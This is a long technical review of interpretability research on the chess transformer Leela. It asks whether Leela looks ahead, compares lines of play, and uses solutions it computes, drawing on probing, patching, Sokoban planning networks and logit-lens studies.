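One reason may be that chess has no equivalent of the legality rule. For any board an experimenter writes into Othello-GPT, a short program can list the moves that should follow. If an experimenter wrote a different third move into Leela, such as a rook check on another square, it would often be unclear which first move should prepare for it. The experiment needs positions where a different plan requires a different first move, and where Leela would plausibly play that move if it expected the plan to work.

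*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives partial evidence from a newer Leela network. The researchers split the network's computation into many small features and tried to interpret each one. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook guards along its row. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A black rook stands on f7, but a knight on g7 blocks its path to the pawn. When the researchers copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

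This edit inserts a specific false fact, and the choice of move changes accordingly. But the fact is about the present board and the mate is immediate, so no future move is involved. Lin and colleagues also say their method recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found and reveals more of the computation behind it, but they present only one position, which cannot show how often this happens.

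The case for look-ahead in Leela is therefore good but incomplete. The probe and the interventions identify the same squares at about the same layers, and the attention weight with the largest effect often links the two squares that the hypothesis predicts. Such close agreement would be surprising if these were separate facts about the present board. But nobody has shown that changing only the represented third move changes the first move.

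### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. Cruz describes information "up to seven moves ahead," counting the move Leela is about to choose as the first. The seventh move is therefore six moves later and is that player's fourth, counting the first.

Cruz reused the existing set of about 22,500 puzzles for the third and fifth moves, although Cruz's paper gives the set's cut-offs as 5% and 70%, while Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%. For the seventh move, Cruz collected another 2,200 puzzles under looser conditions. The weak network could assign the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious.

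Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect for the seventh move was small, and the probe's accuracy for it was only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead, but the test may also partly explain the weak results. The looser conditions check Leela's probabilities only for the first three moves, so Leela may have represented a different seventh move from the one in the recorded line. Patching can also detect a future move only if the altered position interferes with it, and few small changes to a board will spoil the seventh move specifically.

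The probes also decoded the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves, with high accuracy, though surprisingly the fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth. Patching the squares of these replies had no clear effect, so it remains unproven that the network uses this information.

The size of the effects depends strongly on where successive moves land. Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering its landing squares in order of appearance. The knight puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and its third on h4. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares. The table shows how strongly Leela's choice depends on the last square in a run of three moves that starts with one of the player's moves.

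| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

L12H12 follows the same pattern. Patching the head's output had its largest effect in 112 puzzles, where it lowered the log odds by 0.73. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues saw when they split their own data, and it shows how much the simple account of information passing from h4 to g6 depends on the sacrifice.

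The table's ordering also holds for the fifth move, and to some extent for the seventh. In 11223 puzzles, the player sacrifices twice, and L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Leela seems to have learned one mechanism that it applies at several depths, rather than a separate one for each. One exception is 12334 puzzles, where the rule predicts that the head carries information from the fifth move's square, but it carries information from the third's.

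L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that do not. Cruz separately tested puzzles with two good first moves, which can help show whether Leela compares lines.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

A reader who commented on the post by Jenner and colleagues suggests that Leela may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves, instead of looking ahead at all. Early in training, it would learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the column in front of the king. It would sometimes play the move when the combination fails. Later it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

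A network like this would need information about whether h4 is available, so damaging the activations on h4 would make it less likely to play the knight move, as the experiments found. The commenter concludes that these methods cannot separate look-ahead from pattern recognition even in principle, because both need the same information and differ only in how they obtain it.

The puzzle filter does not exclude this explanation. The filter keeps puzzles that a weak network with 390,000 parameters fails to solve, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could store far more patterns. Strong human players also use stored patterns. The commenter says he or she would play the knight move instantly in a fast game, recognising the pattern and checking its conditions without calculating.

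In reply, Jenner describes a spectrum. At one end, a network memorises this combination on these squares. A slightly more general network would also recognise its mirror image, with the king on a8. An even more general one might learn that the black pawn is effectively pinned and so does not really protect g6, which it could then apply to pieces other than a knight. Further small steps lead to a general method for working through future moves. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the attention heads seem to serve the same function in a wide range of positions.

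The pattern explanation may or may not rule out look-ahead, depending on what the patterns produce. If Leela only combines facts about the present board ("h4 is safe," "the rook can reach it," "the king has no escape") into a score for the knight move, it never represents the rook's move and doesn't meet the definition of look-ahead. If the patterns instead mark h4 as the place where the next white piece will land, and the choice of the knight move depends on that mark, Leela meets the definition. It then looks ahead by recognising patterns, much as Othello-GPT turned out to track its board using many narrow rules.

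The evidence favours the second version. A single pair of probe matrices finds the third move's square in thousands of different positions, so Leela appears to mark these squares in a common format, whatever the combination. A collection of unrelated patterns would not require a common format. The reuse of L12H12 for the third and fifth moves also supports this version. However, the strong dependence on sacrifices and checkmates suggests mechanisms specialised to common tactics. Cruz admits being unable to tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

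The commenter uses "look-ahead" more strictly, to mean a procedure that works through the moves and evaluates the final position, so that it can handle combinations it has never seen. The published experiments do not test for this because their puzzles come from ordinary human games and are full of familiar tactics.

The commenter also proposes an experiment to test whether a network can follow its own moves to the end. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to detect forced checkmates. They would remove all examples of one tactical pattern from the checkmate task but keep them in the move-choosing task. If the network can follow its own moves to the end, it should still recognise those checkmates. If it depends on having seen the pattern labelled as mate, it should miss them. Jenner expects the network to succeed if the missing pattern is narrow, but is much less sure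 about a broad one, such as every mate along the back row. He adds that success would be more likely if the two tasks shared most of the network's layers, so the result would need careful interpretation.

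## Does a chess network compare different lines of play?

Jenner and colleagues state in their paper's limitations that they "do not test whether Leela compares multiple different lines of play". All of their puzzles have a single best line.

In a post about the project, published with his colleagues, Jenner says he strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but that he has only anecdotal evidence. He also describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, play some move that generally looks safe. In the knight puzzle, such a network would follow the knight move as far as the rook's mate on h4. If a black piece guarded h4, the network would retreat the rook instead, without having represented what follows from the retreat.

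A change of move is therefore weak evidence that a network compares lines. If an experimenter damaged the activations on h4, both this network and one that had followed and compared both lines would switch from the knight to the rook.

### What a comparison requires

To fit the definition of line comparison, a network must meet three requirements:

1. In a single position, it represents what follows from at least two candidate moves.
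2. It represents how good each of those outcomes is.
3. Its choice depends on which outcome rates higher.

The network with a safe fallback doesn't compare lines of play, because it represents only one continuation. A network that represents two continuations but chooses between them by a fixed preference, such as for lines that start with a check, doesn't compare them either, because it never rates their outcomes.

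Networks that do qualify can work in two different ways. Let v_A and v_B be the network's ratings of what follows from moves A and B, and let z_A and z_B be the two moves' *logits*, the raw scores that the policy head turns into probabilities. In a weak comparison,

z_A = f(v_A) and z_B = f(v_B).

Each move gets a score from its own line, and the output layer picks the highest. In a strong comparison,

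z_A = f(v_A, v_B),

where z_A falls as v_B rises. Some step inside the network weighs the lines against each other before the output layer does. A simple chess program that rates the best continuation of each move and plays the move with the highest rating makes a weak comparison, and most people would still call that search. But anyone who hopes to find the decision being made inside the network needs the strong kind, because in a weak comparison nothing happens between the lines until the last step.

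Leela's design favours a weak comparison. The policy head gets a move's logit by multiplying a vector for the square that the piece leaves by a vector for the square where it lands. A softmax then converts the logits of all legal moves into probabilities:

p_A = e^(z_A) / Σ e^(z_j), summed over all legal moves j.

In the policy head, no move's logit depends on another's, so if Leela compares lines of play, it must do so in the 15 earlier layers.

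Lin and colleagues measured how much a newer Leela network relies on the same features for its two most probable moves. For each move, they found the 100 features with the most influence on its probability, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05%, compared with 0.17% for features drawn at random. It rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. The overlap was 1.63% in positions where one move was clearly more probable and 8.39% where the two were about equally probable.

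Lin and colleagues also switched features off and measured how later features responded. In positions with a clear favourite, switching off a feature changed the later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and those for the rival move by only 1.8%. They call this "parallel reasoning", and it is good evidence that Leela computes the scores of different moves largely separately. It is also some evidence against a strong form of comparison, in which the features for one move must influence those for the other. However, the 1.8% comes from positions with a clear favourite, where a network has little to compare. The features also describe many things besides future moves, so the result doesn't show that either score comes from following a line.

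### Puzzles with two good-looking moves

Cruz ran the most direct test so far. It uses puzzles in which Leela is torn between two first moves, A and B, each of which begins its own line of three moves. Cruz started with about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles and kept only 609, using these main filters:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 0.3.
- After either move, Leela gives at least 0.7 to one reply, and then at least 0.7 to one third move.
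- One of the two lines is the principal variation, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Cruz excluded mates because Leela seems to handle them differently. The puzzles also had to be hard for the weak network Jenner and colleagues used as a filter. For patching, Cruz looked for altered positions in which both first moves remain legal but Leela rates them much lower, so that the alteration would not favour one line.

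Cruz then patched one square at a time and recorded the effect on both first moves. Damaging the activations on the landing square of B's first move consistently made A more probable, and vice versa. Damaging those on the landing square of B's third move often made A more probable too, even though no move in A's line lands on that square. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several sequences of moves.

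The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. They were clearest in the types of puzzle where the attention head L12H12 has a strong influence. Cruz shows results for four groups, of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Cruz also estimates that between half and two thirds of the 609 puzzles had a noticeable gap between the probabilities of the two moves.

L12H12 appears to handle each line separately. It moves information from the square of a line's third move to the square of that line's first move, with little sign of information crossing between lines. A network that compared lines weakly would show this pattern.

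### Why A gains when B loses

The softmax would produce Cruz's main result even if the network did not compare lines of play. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability that move B loses goes to the other moves, and in these puzzles move A has most of the remaining probability.

Suppose Leela gives moves A and B a probability of 0.48 each and all other moves together 0.04. A patch then lowers only B's logit, by 1. This multiplies B's share by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, reducing it from 0.48 to 0.177. The three shares now add up to 0.697, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities.

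| | Probability before | Probability after | Log odds before | Log odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.48 | 0.69 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Move B | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| All other moves | 0.04 | 0.06 | −3.18 | −2.80 |

A's log odds have risen by 0.88, although its own score is exactly what it was. The change in log odds is also what Cruz measures. The formula behind it is

log odds of A = z_A − ln Σ e^(z_j), summed over all legal moves j except A.

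When B holds nearly all of the probability that A does not, B makes up nearly all of this sum, so lowering z_B raises A's log odds by almost the same amount. In a more ordinary puzzle, with A at 0.60 and B at 0.05, the same patch would raise A's log odds by only 0.08. Cruz needed puzzles with two closely matched moves to run the test, but the side effect is largest in those puzzles.

The policy head computes B's score partly from the square of B's first move. Damaging that square in the last layers can therefore lower B's probability and raise A's, even in a network that has never represented a second line.

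If damaging the information on B's third-move square makes A more probable, the simplest explanation is that the damage lowered B's score. B's score then depends on information stored where B's follow-up would land, and the same argument applies to A. This supports the claim that Leela represents both continuations, although, as with a single line, the information could be a fact about the present board. The evidence that Leela rates the lines is weaker. Damaging the information lowers the move's score, so the information bears on how good the move is, but nobody has decoded a rating for either line. The choice between the moves depends on which line scores higher, but the output layer alone can account for that. The experiment is therefore some evidence for a weak comparison but none for a strong one.

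The evidence for even a weak comparison is incomplete, because Cruz reports averages over groups of puzzles. If Leela followed only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half, both effects would still appear in the averages, even though Leela never followed both lines in the same position. Cruz could check this by counting the puzzles in which damage to *each* third-move square lowers the score of that line's first move.

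To test for a strong comparison, one can measure A against moves that belong to neither line. For any such move c,

p_A / p_c = e^(z_A − z_c),

and B's logit has dropped out. In the example above, A is 12 times as probable as all the other moves together, both before the patch and after it. If damaging B's third-move square raised this ratio in real puzzles, A's own score would have gone up relative to the rest, which the softmax cannot explain. The test needs no new runs of the network, since Leela gives a probability for every legal move each time. It would still need a control, such as equal damage to other squares, in case the damaged square matters to A's line for some other reason.

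The distinction can matter a lot, as in the logits Lin and colleagues published for their position with the queen mate on h7. Their network gives the mate a probability of 28.8%, and gives two other moves 35.8% and 26.1%. When they switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the mate's probability rose to 90.6%. Its log odds rose by about 3.2, but its own logit rose by only 1.5, from 2.04 to 3.53. The rest of the gain came from the other two moves, whose logits fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and from 1.95 to −2.24. Someone who saw only the probabilities would put the rise in the mate's own logit at more than twice its actual size. The feature detects something on the present board, so this result is not evidence about lines of play.

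### Two routes to mate

The experiment Filan suggested to Jenner, with one mate through a knight and another through a rook, would test whether the network's choice of move depends on both lines. Jenner replied that his team had briefly tried something similar and never published it. They used a few positions where either of two first moves begins a mating sequence, and measured the value head's output rather than the choice of move. The evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the two moves, but fell when they intervened on both, as if the network no longer found a mate. Jenner describes this as "some kind of logical 'or' or maximum structure".

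This check avoids the normalisation problem. The value head gives one estimate for the whole position and does not divide probability among moves, so nothing forces one line to gain when the other loses. A network that rated the position by its best available line would behave as Jenner describes, because

v = max(v_A, v_B)

stays high until both lines fail.

However, a network that only added up signs of danger to the enemy king could behave in the same way, because a win probability cannot go above 1. Suppose a position without any mate has log odds of −3 for a win, and each available mate adds 6. With both mates, the log odds are 9 and the win probability is 99.99%. With one mate gone, the log odds are 3 and the probability is still 95%. With both gone, the probability is 5%, although each intervention lowered the log odds by the same 6. Measuring the value head in log odds would separate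 the two explanations, because a maximum would barely change after the first intervention, while a sum would fall by the same amount each time.

The check also covers only a few positions the team built by hand, and the two mating sequences in them ended in much the same way. Jenner says the team did not turn the check into a real experiment because they saw no easy way to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

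Cruz also lacked suitable puzzles. None of the Lichess puzzles had two different first moves that both force mate on the third move, so Cruz built some by hand. In the simplest one, Leela played neither mate. The attention head L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, but weakly. It attended to them much more strongly after Cruz changed the position to make Leela's preferred move less attractive.

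In these positions, L12H12 also connected the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the *other*, which it hardly did in the 609 puzzles. A strong comparison would need some connection like this, since a good follow-up to B should count against A. But we can't tell from the attention weight how the network uses the information. Here a good follow-up to B may even count in favor of A, because both mates attack the same king, and a sign that the king is in danger could make both first moves look better.

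### Does Leela notice that it is winning?

If Leela chose a move because it had followed the line to checkmate and rated the result, we might also expect its value head to rate the position as winning. In September 2024, the commenter who had argued that Leela recognises patterns spanning several moves tested whether it did.

The commenter collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess and to require calculation, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. Removing problems with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White's advantage is so large that several moves win, and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move,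 of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten White moves.

Leela's top move was the right one in slightly more than half of the problems. Three other results led the commenter to doubt that it had found these moves by calculating:

- Leela solved the deeper mates *more* often than the shallower ones, although longer calculations are harder for people and for search programs.
- In the mates it solved, its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40%, regardless of how long the mate was. In those it missed, the average was about 30%.
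- The predicted chance fell to almost zero when White was far enough behind in material, even in problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

A person who is a queen down becomes confident of winning once they find a forced mate, but Leela's estimates showed no such jump in confidence. The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles, but accepted that the results would also fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

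The result on depth is the least convincing of the three. The commenter attributes it to composers of short mates having to put all their ingenuity into the first move, which makes that move more surprising. Depth and surprise therefore vary together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Long mates are also weak evidence about short look-ahead. A mate in eight ends on the fifteenth move, counting both players' moves, and Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead was already fading at the seventh.

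The win estimates are harder to explain away. A network that had represented the mate, rated it as a win and passed that rating to its value head should not report a 40% chance of winning. But the policy head chooses the move and the value head produces the estimate, so information about a future move could affect the choice while having little influence on the estimate. The estimates are therefore evidence against a complete search that ends in an evaluation of the position, and weaker evidence against any use of future moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that when the first move of each line is played on the board, the value head usually rates the position after the right move higher, even in puzzles where Leela chooses a different move. But this comparison takes a separate run of the network for each move, so it doesn't show that Leela rates both outcomes within one run.

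Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often didn't "know what's going on" and got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural. His team had used its weak-network filter to avoid such lucky successes. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but he disagreed that the new results ruled out a larger role.

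The commenter had considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected people to complain that this would select the puzzles that transformers are bad at. The commenter then conceded that they and Jenner did not disagree much, because Jenner had been careful to claim only look-ahead, while the commenter had argued against *search*, meaning deliberately going through possible outcomes.

They still disagreed about Jenner's spectrum from memorised patterns to a general method. The commenter expected that at some point in training, a network that had learned a real search algorithm would need less stored knowledge and start to discard it, and thought Leela had not reached that point. Jenner doubted that such a point exists, but agreed that Leela probably uses most of its parameters for stored knowledge and patterns. The commenter also proposed fine-tuning Leela on *helpmates*, problems in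 which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general method for following moves should transfer to these much better than a store of ordinary tactics would. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so even a positive result might not resolve their disagreement.

### What a comparison looks like in Sokoban

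Researchers have found much clearer evidence in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its actions would do. The network keeps a memory with a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, and updates it several times before each action. To count as planning for Bush and colleagues, a network must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

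They first trained linear probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer of the memory holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Across the whole board, their readings form connected arrows that lead from boxes to targets.

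The arrows at each update show how a plan forms. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once, until they meet. In some levels, the network first lays out a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra updates, the plan matched the later moves better and better.

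Bush and colleagues then altered the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and 200 in which a box could. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so when the added directions came from untrained probes.

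| Route and probe | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Researchers wrote a chosen plan into another network, and the network carried it out instead of just playing worse. Nobody has managed this kind of experiment with Leela. The evidence that the other network *evaluates* plans is weaker, because it rests on examples where the network dropped one route and replaced it with another.

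Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the mechanism in a network of the same type and found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square, and many channels stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will at some point be pushed right. Clearing what 59 such path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

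The network builds its plan with small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some extend a path by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Targets produce positive values, and walls and other obstacles produce negative ones, so the values work somewhat like ratings. The same weights carry the negative values back along the path until that stretch disappears and another route can take its place.

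When two routes for a box remain, the network selects one. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the stronger activation grows and the weaker one fades. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Both were nearly equally active at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

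The network compares lines of play in a strong sense. It represents two continuations from the same position, each with its own strength, and the stronger one suppresses the weaker through an internal connection. Removing that connection removes the choice between them, which no effect of the output layer could explain. The researchers found the same suppression in four more networks that they had trained separately.

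The ratings are crude, though, because the values in the path channels do not record how long a route is, even though each step reduces the player's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects box and target sooner, which gives it a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues used this effect to make the network choose the longer of two routes. In the level with two equal routes, a slight built-in bias towards one direction decided the choice.

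These results show that training on rewards can produce a network that compares plans, but they are only weak evidence that Leela does. The Sokoban networks update a memory many times and carry it from one action to the next, so they can gradually strengthen one plan and weaken another. Leela would have to finish any comparison in a single pass through 15 layers.

Sokoban also has no opponent. A Sokoban network only has to find one route that works, but a chess move is only as good as the position after the opponent's *best* reply. If r stands for a possible reply, then

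v_A = min over r of v(A, r).

The output layer can choose the highest score among Leela's own first moves, but it can't choose the opponent's reply. A network that rated a first move by following its consequences would have to weigh the possible replies against each other in an earlier layer. The published experiments avoid positions that would require this, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with an obvious reply and Cruz required Leela to give one reply a probability of at least 0.7. In the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team didn't study it closely enough to include it in the paper. Positions in which the opponent has two good replies would be a promising place to look for this kind of comparison in Leela.

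## Does a chess network play the move that its look-ahead finds?

Most of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles it solves, because Jenner and colleagues filtered out the ones it gets wrong. In a study first posted in 2025, Sandmann and colleagues examined these failures and found thousands of puzzles where Leela showed the usual signs of look-ahead along the winning line but chose a different move.

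In one of their examples, Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1, which forces checkmate on the third move. The researchers read off a probability for this capture after each of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. The probability is 88.3% after layer 12, 30.6% after layer 13, and 5.8% in the final output. Leela's top move instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing by the equivalent of about five pawns.

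### Reading a move from every layer

These readings come from the *logit lens*, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. A language model normally multiplies its activations by a matrix W after the last layer to get a score for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix after an earlier layer n,

scores after layer n = W hₙ,

and so gives the prediction that the model would make if it stopped there. Leela has a policy head instead of a single matrix, so Sandmann and colleagues apply the policy head to the activations of all 64 squares.

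Leela also needs an adjustment, because it rescales its activations twice in every layer. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square by itself. Both have the form

h ← LayerNorm(αh + F(h)),

where F(h) is what the step adds, α is a constant of about 2.34, and LayerNorm does the rescaling. The policy head expects activations that have gone through all of these rescalings. To read layer n, the researchers therefore set F to zero in every later step and kept the rescaling. They also removed the constants that the later rescalings add, but keeping those changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

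*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the logit lens assumes earlier activations are already in the format the output layer uses. This assumption can fail badly in language models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top predictions in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most common tokens, and describes these predictions as hard to trust. Some researchers correct the format by training a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, but this would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

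They tested their version by using each layer's readings to choose chess moves, in a tournament between the layers and as bots on Lichess. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Moves read after | Tournament | Lichess, rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
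| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2268 | 2237 |

The tournament rating rises at every layer, which would be unlikely if the readings were mostly noise. It rises quickly up to layer 5, slowly until about layer 10, and then steeply. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports something similar in an eight-layer network with an adjustable playing level. At higher levels, the attention heads that most influence knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, are deeper in the network.

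Leela's late layers mostly reorder the moves, rather than just strengthening an early favourite. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves correlates little with the final ranking, although its probabilities are about as spread out as the final ones.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the right move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In these puzzles, the right move still has a median probability of 15.9% in the final output.

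The filter for forgotten puzzles that call for look-ahead was much the same as the one Jenner and colleagues used. It had an added requirement that Leela give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the right earlier moves were on the board. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles also occurred in several other Leela networks of different sizes.

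The right move is a check in 76.9% of the forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, and 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Part of this pattern comes from the filter, which selects for sacrifices even among solved puzzles. In a fairer comparison, on 10,000 Lichess puzzles without the filter, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones.

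However, a forgotten puzzle does not prove that look-ahead found the right move, because a move can rank first in an intermediate layer for other reasons. Leela's early layers tend to favour captures, whether or not they work. In the example, the queen's capture on f1 already ranks first after layer 0, with 45.7%, long before the attention head L12H12 could have carried any information about a later move.

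### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In the first, patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The effect faded after layer 11, as patching the first move's square began to have the larger effect. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if the effect of patching the third move's square was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles in this test met that threshold.

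In the second experiment, they removed the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's. This lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example with the queen, it cut the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the four other heads Cruz had identified showed a similar pattern, and two had no visible effect.

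The third experiment used the two-step probe, which decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers had to give the probe the landing square of the right first move, because Leela's own choice was wrong. The result shows that the winning continuation can be decoded *given that first move*, but as with the solved puzzles, much of it may be predictable from the board itself.

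The earlier results leave open whether look-ahead caused the right move to rank first. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles that had passed the patching test and in which the right move ranked first after layer 13. They removed attention weights and again read the moves after layer 13.

| Weights removed | Right move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| The link in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first's | 29.9% |
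| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The right move often led only narrowly at this layer, which explains why even the controls sometimes displaced it, but the difference from the controls is still large. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures for the look-ahead links as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore put the right move in the lead in many of these puzzles, though a general tendency to favor captures and checks may have been enough in the others.

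Removing the look-ahead link makes the right move less probable even in Leela's final output, so Leela uses the solution it computes, but other influences outweigh it. The paper's statement that Leela computes the solution "but does not use it" is therefore slightly too strong.

Look-ahead can therefore affect a move's score without deciding which move the network plays, so a wrong move doesn't show that look-ahead was absent. The commenter who doubted that Leela calculates tested it on composed problems, and it missed nearly half of them. Those misses alone don't show whether Leela represented the winning line.

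### A late shift towards safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the attention step of the last layer, so the final feed-forward step must displace it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause is a general preference for safe moves, which helps Leela in ordinary games but works against sacrifices.

To measure such preferences, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. Each term c scores one property of a position, such as the safety of the player's king. The preference of layer n for that property is

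Δcₙ = Σ πₙ(m) × [c(position after m) − c(present position)], summed over all legal moves m,

where πₙ(m) is the probability that the layer's reading gives to move m. It is the average change in the property if one picked moves with those probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

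This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried to reverse the shift. For each property, they computed the direction in the activations that most increases the final output's preference for it, averaged over positions and squares. They then changed the activations on all 64 squares at one layer by

h′ = h + βsv,

where v is that direction with length 1, s is the average length of the activations at that layer, and β sets the strength. A negative β makes the network care less about the property.

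The best setting was layer 13 with β = −0.5 for the property of reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers chose it using the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, then applied it to the filtered set of forgotten puzzles, leaving out the 53 that were in both sets. With it, Leela played the right move in 71.7% of the remaining puzzles.

With the same setting, Leela solved 519 of the unfiltered puzzles that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. The researchers also chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times, to avoid choosing and testing a setting on the same puzzles. The share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions did much worse than the directions for safety under the same procedure.

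Solving the forgotten puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that Leela recovered its earlier solutions. In 98.3% of these puzzles, the winning line starts with a check, a capture or a sacrifice, so making Leela more aggressive would probably help whatever had caused the mistake. The best setting also solved 34.4% of the unfiltered puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover.

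Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by measuring how well each Stockfish term separates moves such as captures and checks from other moves. Terms that separated them better also tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, while the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

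Steering at layer 2, long before the right move loses its lead, provides stronger support. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles but hardly changed the right move's probability in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer. The steering therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late shift away from the right move, not by helping Leela find better moves earlier.

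The late shift can also help the network. After layer 13, the right move ranked first in only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the last layer corrected the choice in about 5,500 of them. It switched from the right move to a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles.

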